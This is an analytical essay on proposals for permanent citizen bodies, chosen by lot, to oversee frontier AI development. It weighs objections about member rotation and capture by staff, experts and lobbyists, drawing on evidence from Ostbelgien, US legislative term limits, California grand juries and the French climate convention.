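# Institutional Objections to Permanent Citizen Oversight of AI Development

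## Standing citizen bodies and the case for using them on AI

A standing citizen body is a permanent public institution whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot for limited terms. Since about 2023, a number of political theorists, lawyers, universities and campaign groups have called for such bodies to help govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. These are still proposals. The best-known permanent citizen bodies, in Belgium and Paris, deal with ordinary public business, so most of the evidence about how such bodies behave comes from subjects other than AI.

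### How such a body works

Choosing members by lot is called sortition. A lottery alone rarely yields a cross-section of the public because many of those invited decline, so organisers usually add quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs did this in March 2024 for an assembly on information integrity and online advertising. It sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and got thousands of valid replies. From these it drew 447 people with the same mix of gender, education, residence and occupation as the population, according to Audrey Tang, then the minister.

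Members then deliberate by hearing evidence, debating it and looking for recommendations that most of them can support. DemocracyNext's *Impact Report 2025*, from an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, puts the size of these assemblies at roughly 20 to 200 people. It also lists rotation, in which people take turns representing others and being represented, as a defining principle. Standing bodies rotate their members through fixed terms, often staggered so that only some members leave at a time.

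Because its members change, a standing citizen body needs permanent staff, called the secretariat, to organise its work. The secretariat can be very small. newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), a design paper for the Belgian body described below, gives the job to one full-time employee, who draws the lots, prepares the information for each assembly and lists the experts it might hear.

Most citizens' assemblies are convened by a government to consider a single question and dissolve once they have reported. In *From Projects to Permanence*, MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 assemblies worldwide, of which only around 25 have been institutionalised, typically through law or regulation. Some of these may call a new assembly at intervals, with no continuing membership in between.

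A parliamentary committee is also permanent, but its members owe their seats to voters and parties and usually hope to keep them. A regulator's members are appointed. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) has called for a new federal regulator, ideally with five members and some independence from the president, similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A country can have both an expert regulator and a citizen body, and some of the AI proposals depend on having both.

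### The Belgian model, Paris and Brussels

The German-speaking Community in eastern Belgium, or Ostbelgien, has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, but Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* explains that it has its own legislative powers. On 25 February 2019 its parliament voted to create a permanent Citizens' Council, which started work that September. Under the founding rules, set out in Claudia Chwalisz's *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (2019), the council had 24 members and an 18-month cycle, with eight members replaced every six months. Chwalisz is not a neutral source, because she helped to design the model and later founded DemocracyNext.

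The council chooses a question and convenes a separate citizens' assembly to answer it, rather than drafting policy itself. The assembly has 25 to 50 members chosen at random, according to *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (2023), a legal analysis of the scheme. They spend several days hearing experts and drafting recommendations. The council then tracks what parliament does with those recommendations. Council members are former assembly members, so each has already taken part in at least one deliberation.

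Parliament makes the final decision on recommendations but must explain it. According to GrenzEcho's *Wenn ostbelgische Bürger Politik machen* (2019), a local newspaper report from the day of the vote, a parliamentary committee works with the responsible ministers to state whether and how it will act on each recommendation. The committee must give separate reasons for any refusal, and it then discusses its position with the assembly's members in public. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) ranks the council as the Community's third fundamental democratic institution, alongside parliament and the executive. That ranking is generous, since the council cannot pass laws, but it does reflect how firmly the decree establishes the council.

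The rules have since changed. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), written by members of a research team that has followed the experiment from the start, reports that a third of the council now turns over after each assembly. The local broadcaster BRF likewise reports that parliament brought council terms into line with the assemblies. Descriptions of the model often repeat the founding rule of turnover every six months, which no longer applies. Parliament had also planned for one to three assemblies a year, but this proved too much for the staff and the council to follow up, so the decree now foresees five in each parliamentary term, or about one a year. The requirement that a topic from the public carry 100 signatures was also dropped, because hardly any did.

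The amendment that matters most for any body meant to oversee powerful interests lets the bureau of parliament, where the political groups settle the parliamentary agenda, propose topics to the council. At least one of the topics the council picks should now come from the bureau. Velghe and colleagues see a possible benefit, since citizens would be advising on matters that parliament is about to take up anyway, but they also want someone to monitor how much of the council's agenda parliament ends up controlling. Meanwhile, the council has gained more access to ministers in practice. It regularly calls informal meetings with them, although the original decree promised it only written updates.

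Paris has a permanent citizens' assembly too, which Chwalisz also helped to design (DemocracyNext, 2023). Her essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* covers the collaborative drafting process that moves the Paris assembly's recommendations towards implementation. Brussels has also institutionalised citizen deliberation, but Velghe and colleagues doubt that its model is as safe from a change of government as Ostbelgien's, which an official decree requires the authorities to keep running.

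### Who has proposed permanent oversight of AI

Few of the many calls for a standing body on AI include a design for one. The fullest design comes from Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) starts from the "constitutions" in which AI companies set down the values their models should follow, and which a small number of private actors currently write. Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve two-year terms beginning with a three-month briefing on AI. Government and industry experts would compile the training material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would probably vet it.

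The Council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The three would stand for two years, but CAISI could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments if advances in AI capabilities made one outdated sooner. Companies could decline to adopt an approved constitution, but they would lose federal contracts that require one. Frazier expects few to give up those contracts, and thinks private customers would also come to prefer approved models.

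Frazier calls this a brief sketch, and it leaves large questions open. The phrase "subsequent Councils" suggests that all 100 members would leave together, a much more drastic rotation than Ostbelgien's. CAISI would help to train the members, analyse the candidates for them and decide when to recall them, so the Council would depend heavily on one agency that its members do not control.

One Project, an organisation co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, proposes a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI is for, which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth it creates. A technical body of experts, answerable to the assemblies, would turn those decisions into enforceable standards. Governments would do most of the enforcement, for instance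 by controlling the advanced chips that frontier models need. The plan describes enforcement at length but gives very little detail about the assemblies, including no number of members or length of term.

In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) recommends a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society that would hear from children, among others. The recommendation grew out of a one-day event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public. The university's announcement, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, calls for a permanent and properly resourced body but does not specify its size, terms or legal powers.

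Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has put forward several versions of the idea over time. In Fortune (2023), she, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang imagined a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights, with local assemblies working out particular policies. Before the 2024 Davos meeting, she and Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation argued for a permanent global assembly that could take up AI. Their article, *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly* (Democracy Without Borders), also revived a suggestion she had made with the philosopher John Tasioulas that a citizens' assembly could replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board or sit beside them.

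By August 2026, Landemore thought there was too little time to begin with assemblies. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes starting with a fast online consultation run through the AI companies' own chatbots. Online deliberation, followed by national and global assemblies, would later correct the results. The process would end with a statement of principles that had moral weight but no legal force, so it would hardly amount to permanent oversight.

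A month later, Landemore and Tang returned to the idea of a citizens' assembly, for a different reason. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that every company and country in the AI race would gain from a shared slowdown, but each will hold back only if it trusts the others to do the same. That trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies hire them and set the thresholds they judge by. The assembly Landemore and Tang propose would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

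Other proposals are less detailed. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, recorded that the panel, a group from across England that spent a week following the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, asked for a global governing body made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments. Connected by Data, the campaign group behind the panel's bulletins, ran a workshop on a global assembly for AI the following summer, announced in *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly* (2024). A cheaper option appears in the group's later *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), in which an expert group with a budget would commission work on AI from existing citizen bodies. A standing assembly on climate, for example, would take up AI's environmental effects. Connected by Data is now interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI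 governance. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel citizen juries on safety, the economy, rights and global commons, with a further jury to settle conflicts between them.

Of these, only Frazier's plan specifies a size, a term, a training period, a defined task and a way to make companies comply. Anyone testing the idea has to rely on bodies that do other work and on the older debate about sortition.

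### The case in its advocates' terms

Advocates object that the people affected by AI have little say in how it is developed. One Project argues that AI already shapes what people see, which jobs they hear about and which loans they get, while the handful of companies building it answer only to their investors. Good intentions do not help much, because each chief executive believes that a competitor will move first. On its AI governance page, DemocracyNext similarly objects to leaving the technology's direction to a narrow elite.

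Advocates of standing citizen bodies can cite recent American events. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes how the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September 2026 to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also setting up and funding a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modelled it on the body through which American brokers police themselves, but that body works under a federal regulator, while nobody oversees the new one. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

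The argument so far supports public control of some kind, which an elected parliament could provide, so advocates go on to argue that elected politicians are unsuited to the job. Chwalisz said on the podcast Denizen that elections bring short horizons, campaign finance and the lobbying that goes with it, while people chosen by lot cannot be thinking about re-election because they cannot stand for it. One Project says that a citizens' assembly has no donors to please. Frazier focuses more on capacity and trust, arguing that Congress is slow, that few Americans think well of it, and that a large share of the public would reject whatever values it chose for AI models simply because Congress had chosen them.

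The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* summarises, without endorsing, the argument that a large and varied group picked at random can pool its members' knowledge and reach better answers than ordinary politics, with less polarisation. One Project adds that citizens would set limits and goals and leave the rest, including model design, to experts.

A one-off assembly could also set goals, so making the body permanent needs a separate justification. MacDonald-Nelson and colleagues point out that one-off assemblies depend on political will at a particular moment. AI adds a second reason, because a rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next. Frazier therefore limits each constitution to two years.

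The point about who decides is hard to dispute. The point about donors is sound, but staff, experts and funding could still influence a panel. The evidence of public demand is real but somewhat weak. One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping" to set AI rules, but someone could support that and still oppose a panel whose decisions are binding. One Project is also imprecise about precedents. It calls the French climate convention's recommendations binding, while Landemore and Wilson claim only that the convention influenced a climate bill.

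### Five objections, and why the body's powers matter

Critics of a standing body for AI can raise at least five objections to its design:

1. Members leave at about the time they have learned enough to be useful, so the body never builds up the knowledge that overseeing AI takes.
2. Staff, invited experts or funders come to steer the body, because they stay and the members go.
3. Real oversight requires confidential information about AI models, and companies and governments cannot safely give it to ordinary people picked by lot.
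4. Nobody elected the members, and if they decide badly nobody can vote them out.
5. Careful deliberation takes weeks or months, and AI moves faster than that.

The objections about rotation, capture and accountability come from the general debate on sortition and apply as much to a housing assembly as to one on AI. Secrecy and speed are more serious concerns for AI than for most other fields. Xiyue (2026) raises both in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. When an AI system fails dangerously, someone has to work out quickly what happened, and giving an assembly the technical details could itself create a hazard. One Project replies to the objection about speed that an assembly can produce policy in weeks. That is quick for a legislature, but an emergency calls for a faster response.

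How much this matters depends on what the body is allowed to do. The weakest bodies give advice that a government can ignore. Ostbelgien's council has somewhat more power, since it chooses questions and parliament must answer. Frazier's Council would set a condition for selling to the federal government, and GAIA's assemblies would set binding limits for the whole industry. A veto over the training or release of a particular model would go further still, but neither Frazier nor One Project proposes one.

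An assembly that only advises on how much risk society should accept from AI needs few company secrets and can take its time, and elected politicians can decline its advice if it gets the answer wrong. The third, fourth and fifth objections therefore lose most of their force. The first two are weakened less, since badly informed or quietly steered advice can still mislead a government that trusts it. If the same assembly could veto releases, it would have to read test results that the company wants to keep private, and decide before the release date. Its mistakes would bind people who cannot remove its members, and lobbyists would have a strong incentive to influence the secretariat.

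Xiyue argues that assemblies are well placed to say in advance which values and risks a society accepts, and to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but not to diagnose a technical incident. In an emergency, Xiyue would have officials act, within limits that an assembly helped set beforehand.

A weaker body is not always safer, though. Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults the public for show, and a purely advisory assembly is the natural tool for that. Formal power is also a poor guide to how much damage an objection can do. The assembly that Landemore and Tang want would be useful because rival companies and governments believed it. It would not need the power to command anyone, but it would lose that usefulness as soon as one side came to think that another controlled its staff.

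## Rotation and the loss of accumulated knowledge

The argument against rotation is that overseeing AI companies takes knowledge that people build up over years, and members of a standing citizen body leave before they have it. If what they have learned leaves with them, the body oversees badly. If it stays with people who do not rotate, such as the secretariat, the regulator and the companies themselves, those people end up doing the overseeing in the body's name.

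Rotation harms some kinds of knowledge more than others. Technical knowledge, such as how developers train a model or what a safety test can detect, probably suffers least. Staff and witnesses can supply much of it, and it goes out of date quickly, so someone who mastered the subject in 2024 would have had to relearn much of it by 2026. Lay people also seem able to learn it. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, read the research on citizens' assemblies as evidence that members can judge very technical questions soundly.

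Procedural skill means knowing which document to ask for, who can answer a question and when an answer is evasive. Newcomers can learn this in months, though the oversight body works less well while they do.

Memory of past promises is easier to lose. Suppose a company promised the body two years ago that it would run a certain test before every release. The promise is on file, but a member who never heard it has no particular reason to look for it.

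Working relationships end when a member leaves. A worried employee at an AI company is more likely to contact someone they have met than a stranger who took over the seat last month. But lobbyists also rely on personal relationships, so the public may benefit when some of these relationships end.

### The arithmetic of staggered terms

The usual remedy is to stagger the terms. Suppose each member serves T months and the body replaces its members in k equal groups, one every T/k months. Just after a replacement, the groups have served 0, T/k, 2T/k and so on, up to (k−1)T/k months, so mean experience is T(k−1)/2k. It then rises by T/k, reaching T(k+1)/2k just before the next replacement. Averaged over time, it is T/2 for any k.

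Under Ostbelgien's founding rules, members served 18-month terms and a third were replaced every six months, so their average experience ranged from six to 12 months. If the whole council were replaced at once, it would range from zero to 18. The average over time is nine months either way, so staggering prevents experience from falling to zero without increasing it overall.

The same holds for trained members. If a newcomer needs six months to become useful, each member is useful for two-thirds of an 18-month term, whether members are replaced in staggered groups or all at once. With three staggered groups, two-thirds of the members are past the learning stage at any time. With full replacement, no members are past it during the first six months of each term, and all of them are for the remaining twelve.

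The table applies the formula to several real and proposed bodies. In *Legislature by Lot*, Gastil and Wright propose a legislative chamber of randomly chosen citizens. In one version, members serve five-year terms and about a fifth of them leave each year. *Ensuring Fair Value* describes the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's single-issue legislatures as having three-year terms and replacing a third of their members each year. California's civil grand juries, panels of residents who investigate local government, normally replace all their members every year, but section 908.2 of the California Penal Code lets a court replace half the jurors every six months.

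| Body | Term (months) | Groups | Mean experience just after a renewal | Average over time | Just before the next renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California grand jury, usual form | 12 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| California grand jury, staggered | 12 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Ostbelgien's council, founding rules | 18 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Frazier's Council, if all leave together | 24 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Guerrero's legislatures | 36 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
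| Gastil and Wright, five-year version | 60 | 5 | 24 | 30 | 36 |

These figures rest on the assumptions that nobody resigns early and that newcomers have no experience. The second is wrong for Ostbelgien, whose council members have already sat in an assembly.

Frazier's Council looks worse than its members' average experience suggests. Because each set of AI constitutions would last as long as a member's term, the Council would presumably choose them soon after its opening briefing. Members would do their most important work when they had the least experience, then spend much of their remaining time on call. Splitting the 100 members into four groups with staggered terms would raise the lowest average experience from zero to nine months.

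Staggering terms does not let members remember anything from longer ago than the length of one term. In a body with 18-month terms, no member was present when a company made a promise two years ago, whether members leave in one group or in six. Only a longer term, or some memory kept outside the membership, can solve this problem. Ostbelgien may have arrived at a longer term by accident. A third of its council now leaves after each roughly annual assembly, so members should serve for about three years.

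### What term limits did to American legislatures

American state legislatures offer the best evidence of what a public body loses when its experienced members leave. Twenty-one states adopted term limits for legislators in the early 1990s, and the limits began forcing members out in 1996. For *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002. The limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won seats, but governors and state agencies gained influence over legislation, while majority-party leaders and committee chairs lost it. Three of the same researchers, Carey, Niemi and Powell, had found a similar shift of power towards governors, and possibly towards legislative staff, in their earlier book *Term Limits in State Legislatures*.

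Legislators can be wrong about who has influence, so budget records are a useful check. Kousser, in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, explains that the states suit this kind of comparison because they share most of their political institutions but differ in whether they limit terms. In earlier work, he had found that legislatures in Colorado, Maine and Oregon changed less of the governor's budget once they had term limits. Over the same period, legislatures in Illinois and New Mexico, which had no limits, gained power.

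Cain and Kousser's *Adapting to Term Limits* (2004) looks more closely at California, where voters in 1990 limited legislators to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate. It compares two budgets from before the limits with two from after, paired by the governor's party and the state of the public finances. For higher education, health care and business services, it measures line by line how far the final budget departed from the governor's proposal. The legislature's changes fell from 19.5% of final spending to 8.4% under Democratic governors, and from 14.4% to 6.8% under Republicans.

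Health care accounts for all of that decline. Its figure dropped from 31.8% to 8.7% in one pair of budgets and from 21.2% to 3.7% in the other. The figure rose slightly in higher education and roughly doubled in business services. A general loss of legislative skill should have shown up in all three areas. Health budgets may demand more specialised knowledge than the others, which would support the objection, but four budgets are too few to rule out another cause specific to health care.

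California's legislature attaches requests for information from state agencies to each budget. These requests also fell, from an average of 199 a year between 1985 and 1990 to 119 a year in the six years after the vote. But the limits did not remove anyone from the Assembly until 1996 or from the Senate until 1998, so the loss of knowledge that the objection describes cannot explain the decline. Cain and Kousser think veterans who could see the end of their careers put less effort into unglamorous work, and the same ballot measure also cut the legislature's expert staff.

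Requests for audits of state agencies also fell after 1990, but recovered between 1997 and 2001, once the newcomers had learned to use them. The later audits covered fewer departments than those before the limits. New members were also about as good at getting bills passed in their first year as new members a decade earlier.

Short time horizons may therefore do as much damage as inexperience. One California Senate chair told the researchers that state agencies "know that they can wait us out". An AI company could also wait out citizens who will leave in 18 months, for example by promising a study and delivering it late, after the members who asked for it had been replaced.

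Experience did matter in the one investigation that Cain and Kousser followed in detail. In 2000, California's insurance commissioner, Charles Quackenbush, resigned during a legislative inquiry into his department's treatment of insurers after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Department staff had recommended more than $3 billion in fines, but the department fined a single company $100,000. That company and two others had meanwhile given $11 million to a foundation that paid for advertisements featuring Quackenbush. Several of the legislators who led the inquiry had long experience in the state capital. They also had outside lawyers and investigators because the Assembly's Speaker was willing to pay for them. The Speaker had also set up an Office of Oversight, but it disappeared in the change of leadership when term limits removed him in 2002.

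Term limits also produce the sudden losses of experience that staggered terms are meant to prevent, because members who arrive together have to leave together. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reports that newcomers made up 60% of Michigan's lower house in 1998 and 84% of its upper house in 2001. California and Arkansas later let members serve all their permitted years in one chamber. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* recommends the same change to even out turnover and give committee members time to learn.

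This evidence applies only roughly to a citizen body. Even California's strict limits allowed legislators six years in one chamber, four times the length of a term under Ostbelgien's founding rules, so inexperience is likely to be a bigger problem for a citizen body. But its members would have one subject to learn rather than dozens, and none would be distracted by running for another office. Niemi and Rulison's review also found no clear evidence that term-limited legislatures pass worse laws. New members depend more on lobbyists for information but are also more suspicious of them, and regular departures break up old friendships between lobbyists and powerful veterans.

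### California's civil grand juries

The civil grand jury is a closer match because it is a permanent investigative body whose lay members rotate quickly. Contra Costa County's has 19 members, who get two weeks of training before a one-year term, according to the Contra Costa Superior Court's *Civil Grand Jury* page. Grand jurors are chosen partly by lot, but people apply for the role and judges nominate them, so a jury is less representative of the public than a citizens' assembly. Each jury largely decides what to investigate, then publishes findings and recommendations. The agencies it criticises must reply within 60 or 90 days.

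By then the jury that wrote the report may have finished its term. The sitting jury has to record and evaluate replies to its predecessor's work, a task that the Orange County Grand Jury's *To Be Continued…Follow-Up For Open Formal Grand Jury Report Responses* (2016) calls "report continuity". Some juries do this well. The Marin County Civil Grand Jury (2025), for example, published an overview of replies from 38 agencies to 72 findings and 59 recommendations from the year before.

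Other grand juries do not consistently follow up on their predecessors' reports. Mendocino County's jury issued a continuity report in 2020, its first in ten years (California Grand Jurors' Association, 2020). The Riverside County Civil Grand Jury (2020) set up a committee on the problem, which identified a lack of consistent follow-up. In 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Teeth in Grand Jury Reports* had already described each new jury as "reinventing the wheel". It cited a 1989 report calling for tougher action on fraudulent charities, which had not led to a uniform county law four years later.

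These are mostly jurors' own accounts, and nobody seems to have measured follow-up across all the counties. Still, they describe the same failure. Jurors can evidently learn enough in a year to investigate an agency and write a critical report, but the system fails later, when someone has to check whether the agency did what it said it would.

Grand juries lose knowledge at each rotation partly because their powers are weak. *Grand Jury Continuity* (2017), a training session by the California Grand Jurors' Association, explains what jurors can do when a reply meets the legal requirements but dodges the issue. They cannot demand another reply, and a court is unlikely to step in, so they can only open a new investigation. An AI oversight body that could insist on a proper second answer would lose less with each rotation, because its new members would not have to start over.

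To preserve experience, California allows a judge to keep up to ten willing grand jurors for a second year. In a jury of 19, keeping ten raises average experience on the first day from zero to a little over six months. That is twice what the Penal Code's staggered option achieves, because some jurors serve longer. A county cannot combine the two, since the staggered option limits everyone to one year. In a body overseeing AI, letting a judge choose who stays would be a mistake, because the judge could keep only the compliant members. Drawing lots among the volunteers would avoid that.

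Other remedies preserve knowledge outside the jury. Counties must keep past reports and replies for five years, and the association encourages each jury to leave its successor a procedures manual and a library. The San Francisco Controller's Office, a permanent part of the city government, also publishes the status of each recommendation, including those that an agency has abandoned. At the request of the 2015–16 jury, it follows up only on recommendations from the three most recent terms, which still cover a far longer period than any juror serves. The Orange County Grand Jury (2023) wanted the county's chief executive to track unfinished promises until agencies had kept them.

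A public register of company commitments, with a due date and current status for each, would copy the useful part of San Francisco's system. New members could read it in an afternoon, and so could journalists. But someone permanent has to decide what counts as a commitment and when a company has met it, so the register would reduce the loss of knowledge while giving more influence to the secretariat or whoever else keeps it.

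Former members can help make up for some of this loss. Gastil and Wright propose that past legislators brief each new intake on the job. In California, former grand jurors help train their successors, and their association's two-day summer seminars draw more than 1,000 jurors, according to the California Courts. Former jurors may also monitor whether agencies follow through, but they have no power to investigate.

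Evidence from California suggests that training cannot fully replace time in the job. Cain and Kousser compared new legislators from before and after the state Assembly opened a training institute. The trained group wrote tidier bills but had no more success in getting them passed. Passing bills is a poor measure of skill at oversight, however, and the researchers recommended more training in oversight.

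### What Athens could do and a modern state cannot

Athens ran much of its government on annual rotation. Owen and Smith describe how it drew the 500 members of its Council by lot each year and allowed nobody to serve more than twice. Groups of fifty took turns handling the main business, each for a tenth of the year, under a chairman who changed daily. The Council prepared the Assembly's work, carried out many of its decisions and oversaw public administration, despite turnover that the objection implies should have made it ineffective.

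Scale explains part of this. Roughly a third of all citizens are thought to have sat on the Council at some time, so a newcomer would have had neighbours and relatives who had served and could share what they had learned. Frazier's 100-member Council would seat about 2,500 people in half a century, in a country of more than 300 million, so few new members would have met a former member unless somebody arranged it.

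Athens also did not use the lottery for jobs that needed special expertise. Citizens elected their generals, for example. Most of the bodies chosen by lot handled business that others brought to them. The Assembly, which any citizen could attend, set the agenda. The popular courts sat for one day, heard both sides and voted without discussing the case. Athens is therefore a good precedent for rapid rotation among people who judge what others put before them, but a weaker one for a small body that must work out for itself what an AI company has failed to mention.

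### How long members should serve

Advocates of sortition disagree about whether members should stay long enough to become experienced. Gastil and Wright think they should. Besides the five-year version, they suggest a two-year term that members could renew once. They reject short-lived panels because only a continuing assembly has time to weigh one policy against another and work out larger solutions. To preserve institutional memory, they would also keep an elected chamber alongside the assembly, possibly without strict term limits.

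A second argument for long terms is that an executive could easily manipulate a chamber that sits only briefly. *Unger* (2018), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, makes this argument and maintains that a chamber chosen by lot should sit for several years, and for longer than the executive it supervises. Few proposals for AI oversight would meet that condition. The heads of the AI companies and the officials who regulate them can expect to stay in their posts longer than any member on an 18-month term.

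Owen and Smith reply that long service would undo what the lottery achieves. They object to Gastil and Wright's chamber, whose terms they call unprecedentedly long for a body chosen by lot. Athenian councillors served at most a year before rotating out. Members of modern assemblies serve even less time. British Columbia's assembly, one of the longest, met on a dozen weekends over less than a year.

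Owen and Smith expect that, over several years, some members would gain influence by holding on to committee posts, and that lobbyists and the media would soon identify them. An elected politician's own party watches and disciplines its members, and rival parties look for misconduct, but a citizen chosen by lot faces neither check. Private meetings and secret ballots, which Gastil and Wright recommend partly to protect against vote-buying, would also make it harder for members to monitor each other. After a few years, the body might consist largely of insiders, even though its members were chosen by lot.

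Instead of the chamber, Owen and Smith propose a pool of 6,000 citizens who train together and rotate every one or two years. For each issue, a lottery would assign 150 to 300 of them to a temporary assembly, so nobody could know far in advance whom to lobby. Those who had just served would sit out the next assembly. But hardly anyone would follow a subject from one assembly to the next, so the organisation running the lotteries and briefings would provide nearly all the continuity.

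Some writers would give up permanence altogether. *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?* (2026) warns that outsiders can study, court and wear down any permanent body, and treats dissolution as essential. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes that elected legislators draft the options and large, short-term juries choose between them. The expertise then stays with the legislators, and jurors need only enough of it to compare the options.

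The disagreement depends on what the body is for, as Owen and Smith partly concede. They accept that a citizen chamber arguably needs small numbers, long service and specialisation to set its own agenda. They would instead take agenda-setting away from it, partly because they could find no body chosen by lot that had done this well. They were writing in 2018, a few months before Ostbelgien's parliament created a council to set agendas. The council has managed to do so, though some topics now come from parliament, and its members serve far shorter terms than Gastil and Wright would want.

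Some of the insider problem comes from holding office within the body, and the Athenian Council shows how to separate office from membership. A body overseeing AI could keep its members for three years, replacing a third each year, while choosing its chair and committee posts by lot every few months. Members would serve long enough to remember what companies had promised, and a lobbyist who had cultivated one chair would soon have to deal with another. Lobbyists would still have enough time to befriend ordinary members, so this would only reduce the problem.

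One well-briefed group serving a short term can probably handle a task like the one Frazier gives his Council, which is to choose among constitutions that others have drafted. But when the task is to check whether companies keep their promises, nobody will put a broken promise on the agenda unless someone remembers it.

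## Capture by secretariats, experts and lobbyists

Critics argue that, over time, a standing citizen body will decide what its staff, its experts or the lobbyists behind them want, and that the public will mistake the result for the view of ordinary people. Members rely on others to frame the question, find witnesses, summarise the evidence and write up the conclusions. Those people have their own opinions and careers, and a company with a lot at stake has good reason to cultivate them. When members rotate, the permanent staff are the people most likely to remember an old promise, and they can choose whether to mention it. Members who are new to a subject also cannot easily tell a fair briefing from a slanted one.

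Hardly anyone disputes that members depend on others, but people disagree about how often members notice when someone is steering them and whether they can do anything about it.

### What counts as capture

Capture is lasting influence that turns a body away from the public it exists to serve and towards some other interest. The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, uses the word for the ways wealthy and powerful actors shape public policy to their own advantage. For a citizen body, the definition has to be a little wider, because a staff member with no money at stake could still direct its work towards a private cause, such as stopping AI development or speeding it up.

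Capture differs from ordinary influence, in which a witness may change members' minds with evidence they can check and opponents can answer. A body that never changed its mind would be useless. Capture also differs from honest error. A body may misjudge a model because the available tests were poor, but over many decisions such mistakes should not consistently favour one side the way a captured body's mistakes would.

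A single decision that pleases an AI company therefore proves little, because the company may have been right. A long run of decisions that favoured the same company on weak evidence would be more suspicious, especially if the body's conclusions changed with its staff while the evidence stayed the same. The best test would be to put the same question to two panels drawn by the same lottery but served by separately appointed staff. With 100 members on each panel, luck in the draw could easily produce a gap between the panels of up to about 14 percentage points in a close vote. Members also influence one another, so the real margin would be wider, and a convincing result would need a very large gap or several pairs of panels.

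Asking members whether they felt free is much cheaper, but someone who has been steered successfully will also say yes.

### From the choice of question to the follow-up

A citizen body is easiest to steer before it meets, through its agenda. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which sat from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair appointed by the government. The government largely determined eight of its topics in advance, according to openDemocracy, and the convention could add two more. The eight left out one of the largest constitutional questions of the day, the abolition of the upper house, which the government had already decided to propose by itself. Members had no say on that question, although they could speak freely about the topics on the list.

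France's Citizens' Convention for Climate provides the fullest evidence about what organisers do once members arrive. From October 2019, it asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice. A governance committee set the agenda and chose most of the experts. *“Co-construction” in Deliberative Democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) was written by members of a group of 30 social scientists who watched the sessions, surveyed the participants and analysed their votes. At least 20 of these researchers attended each session.

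Their study has some weaknesses. Fewer members answered the questionnaires over time, and only about 65 of roughly 160 did so at the last working session. The researchers could not follow every small-group discussion and did not observe the governance committee's meetings. Not all of them were detached from the outcome, since one co-author served on the committee and another, Hélène Landemore, advocates citizens' assemblies on AI.

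The committee divided the members into groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. All five concern the demand for energy. No group was responsible for the supply of energy, so that subject, including the future of nuclear power, went largely undiscussed without anyone having to forbid it.

Organisers can also steer a body through its choice of witnesses. Giraudet and colleagues report that the committee did not always explain why it had invited a particular expert, and did not consistently separate academics from campaigners. It sometimes ignored members' requests for a speaker. When several experts covered the same subject, they spoke in turn and had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. Yet 92% of the members who answered the last survey named these outside experts among their most important sources.

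Expert witnesses can narrow a debate without anyone intending it. Eoin O'Malley, an academic adviser to the Irish Convention, recalls in Village Magazine's *Challenging the Convention convention* that its experts all favoured keeping the country's electoral system, so members spent less time on its flaws than they should have. He had already seen in an experiment that citizen jurors tend to follow experts who agree with one another. O'Malley does not think anyone set out to manipulate the Convention, but he thinks the chair or his team could easily have done so. This is one insider's recollection, though he had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a process he had advised.

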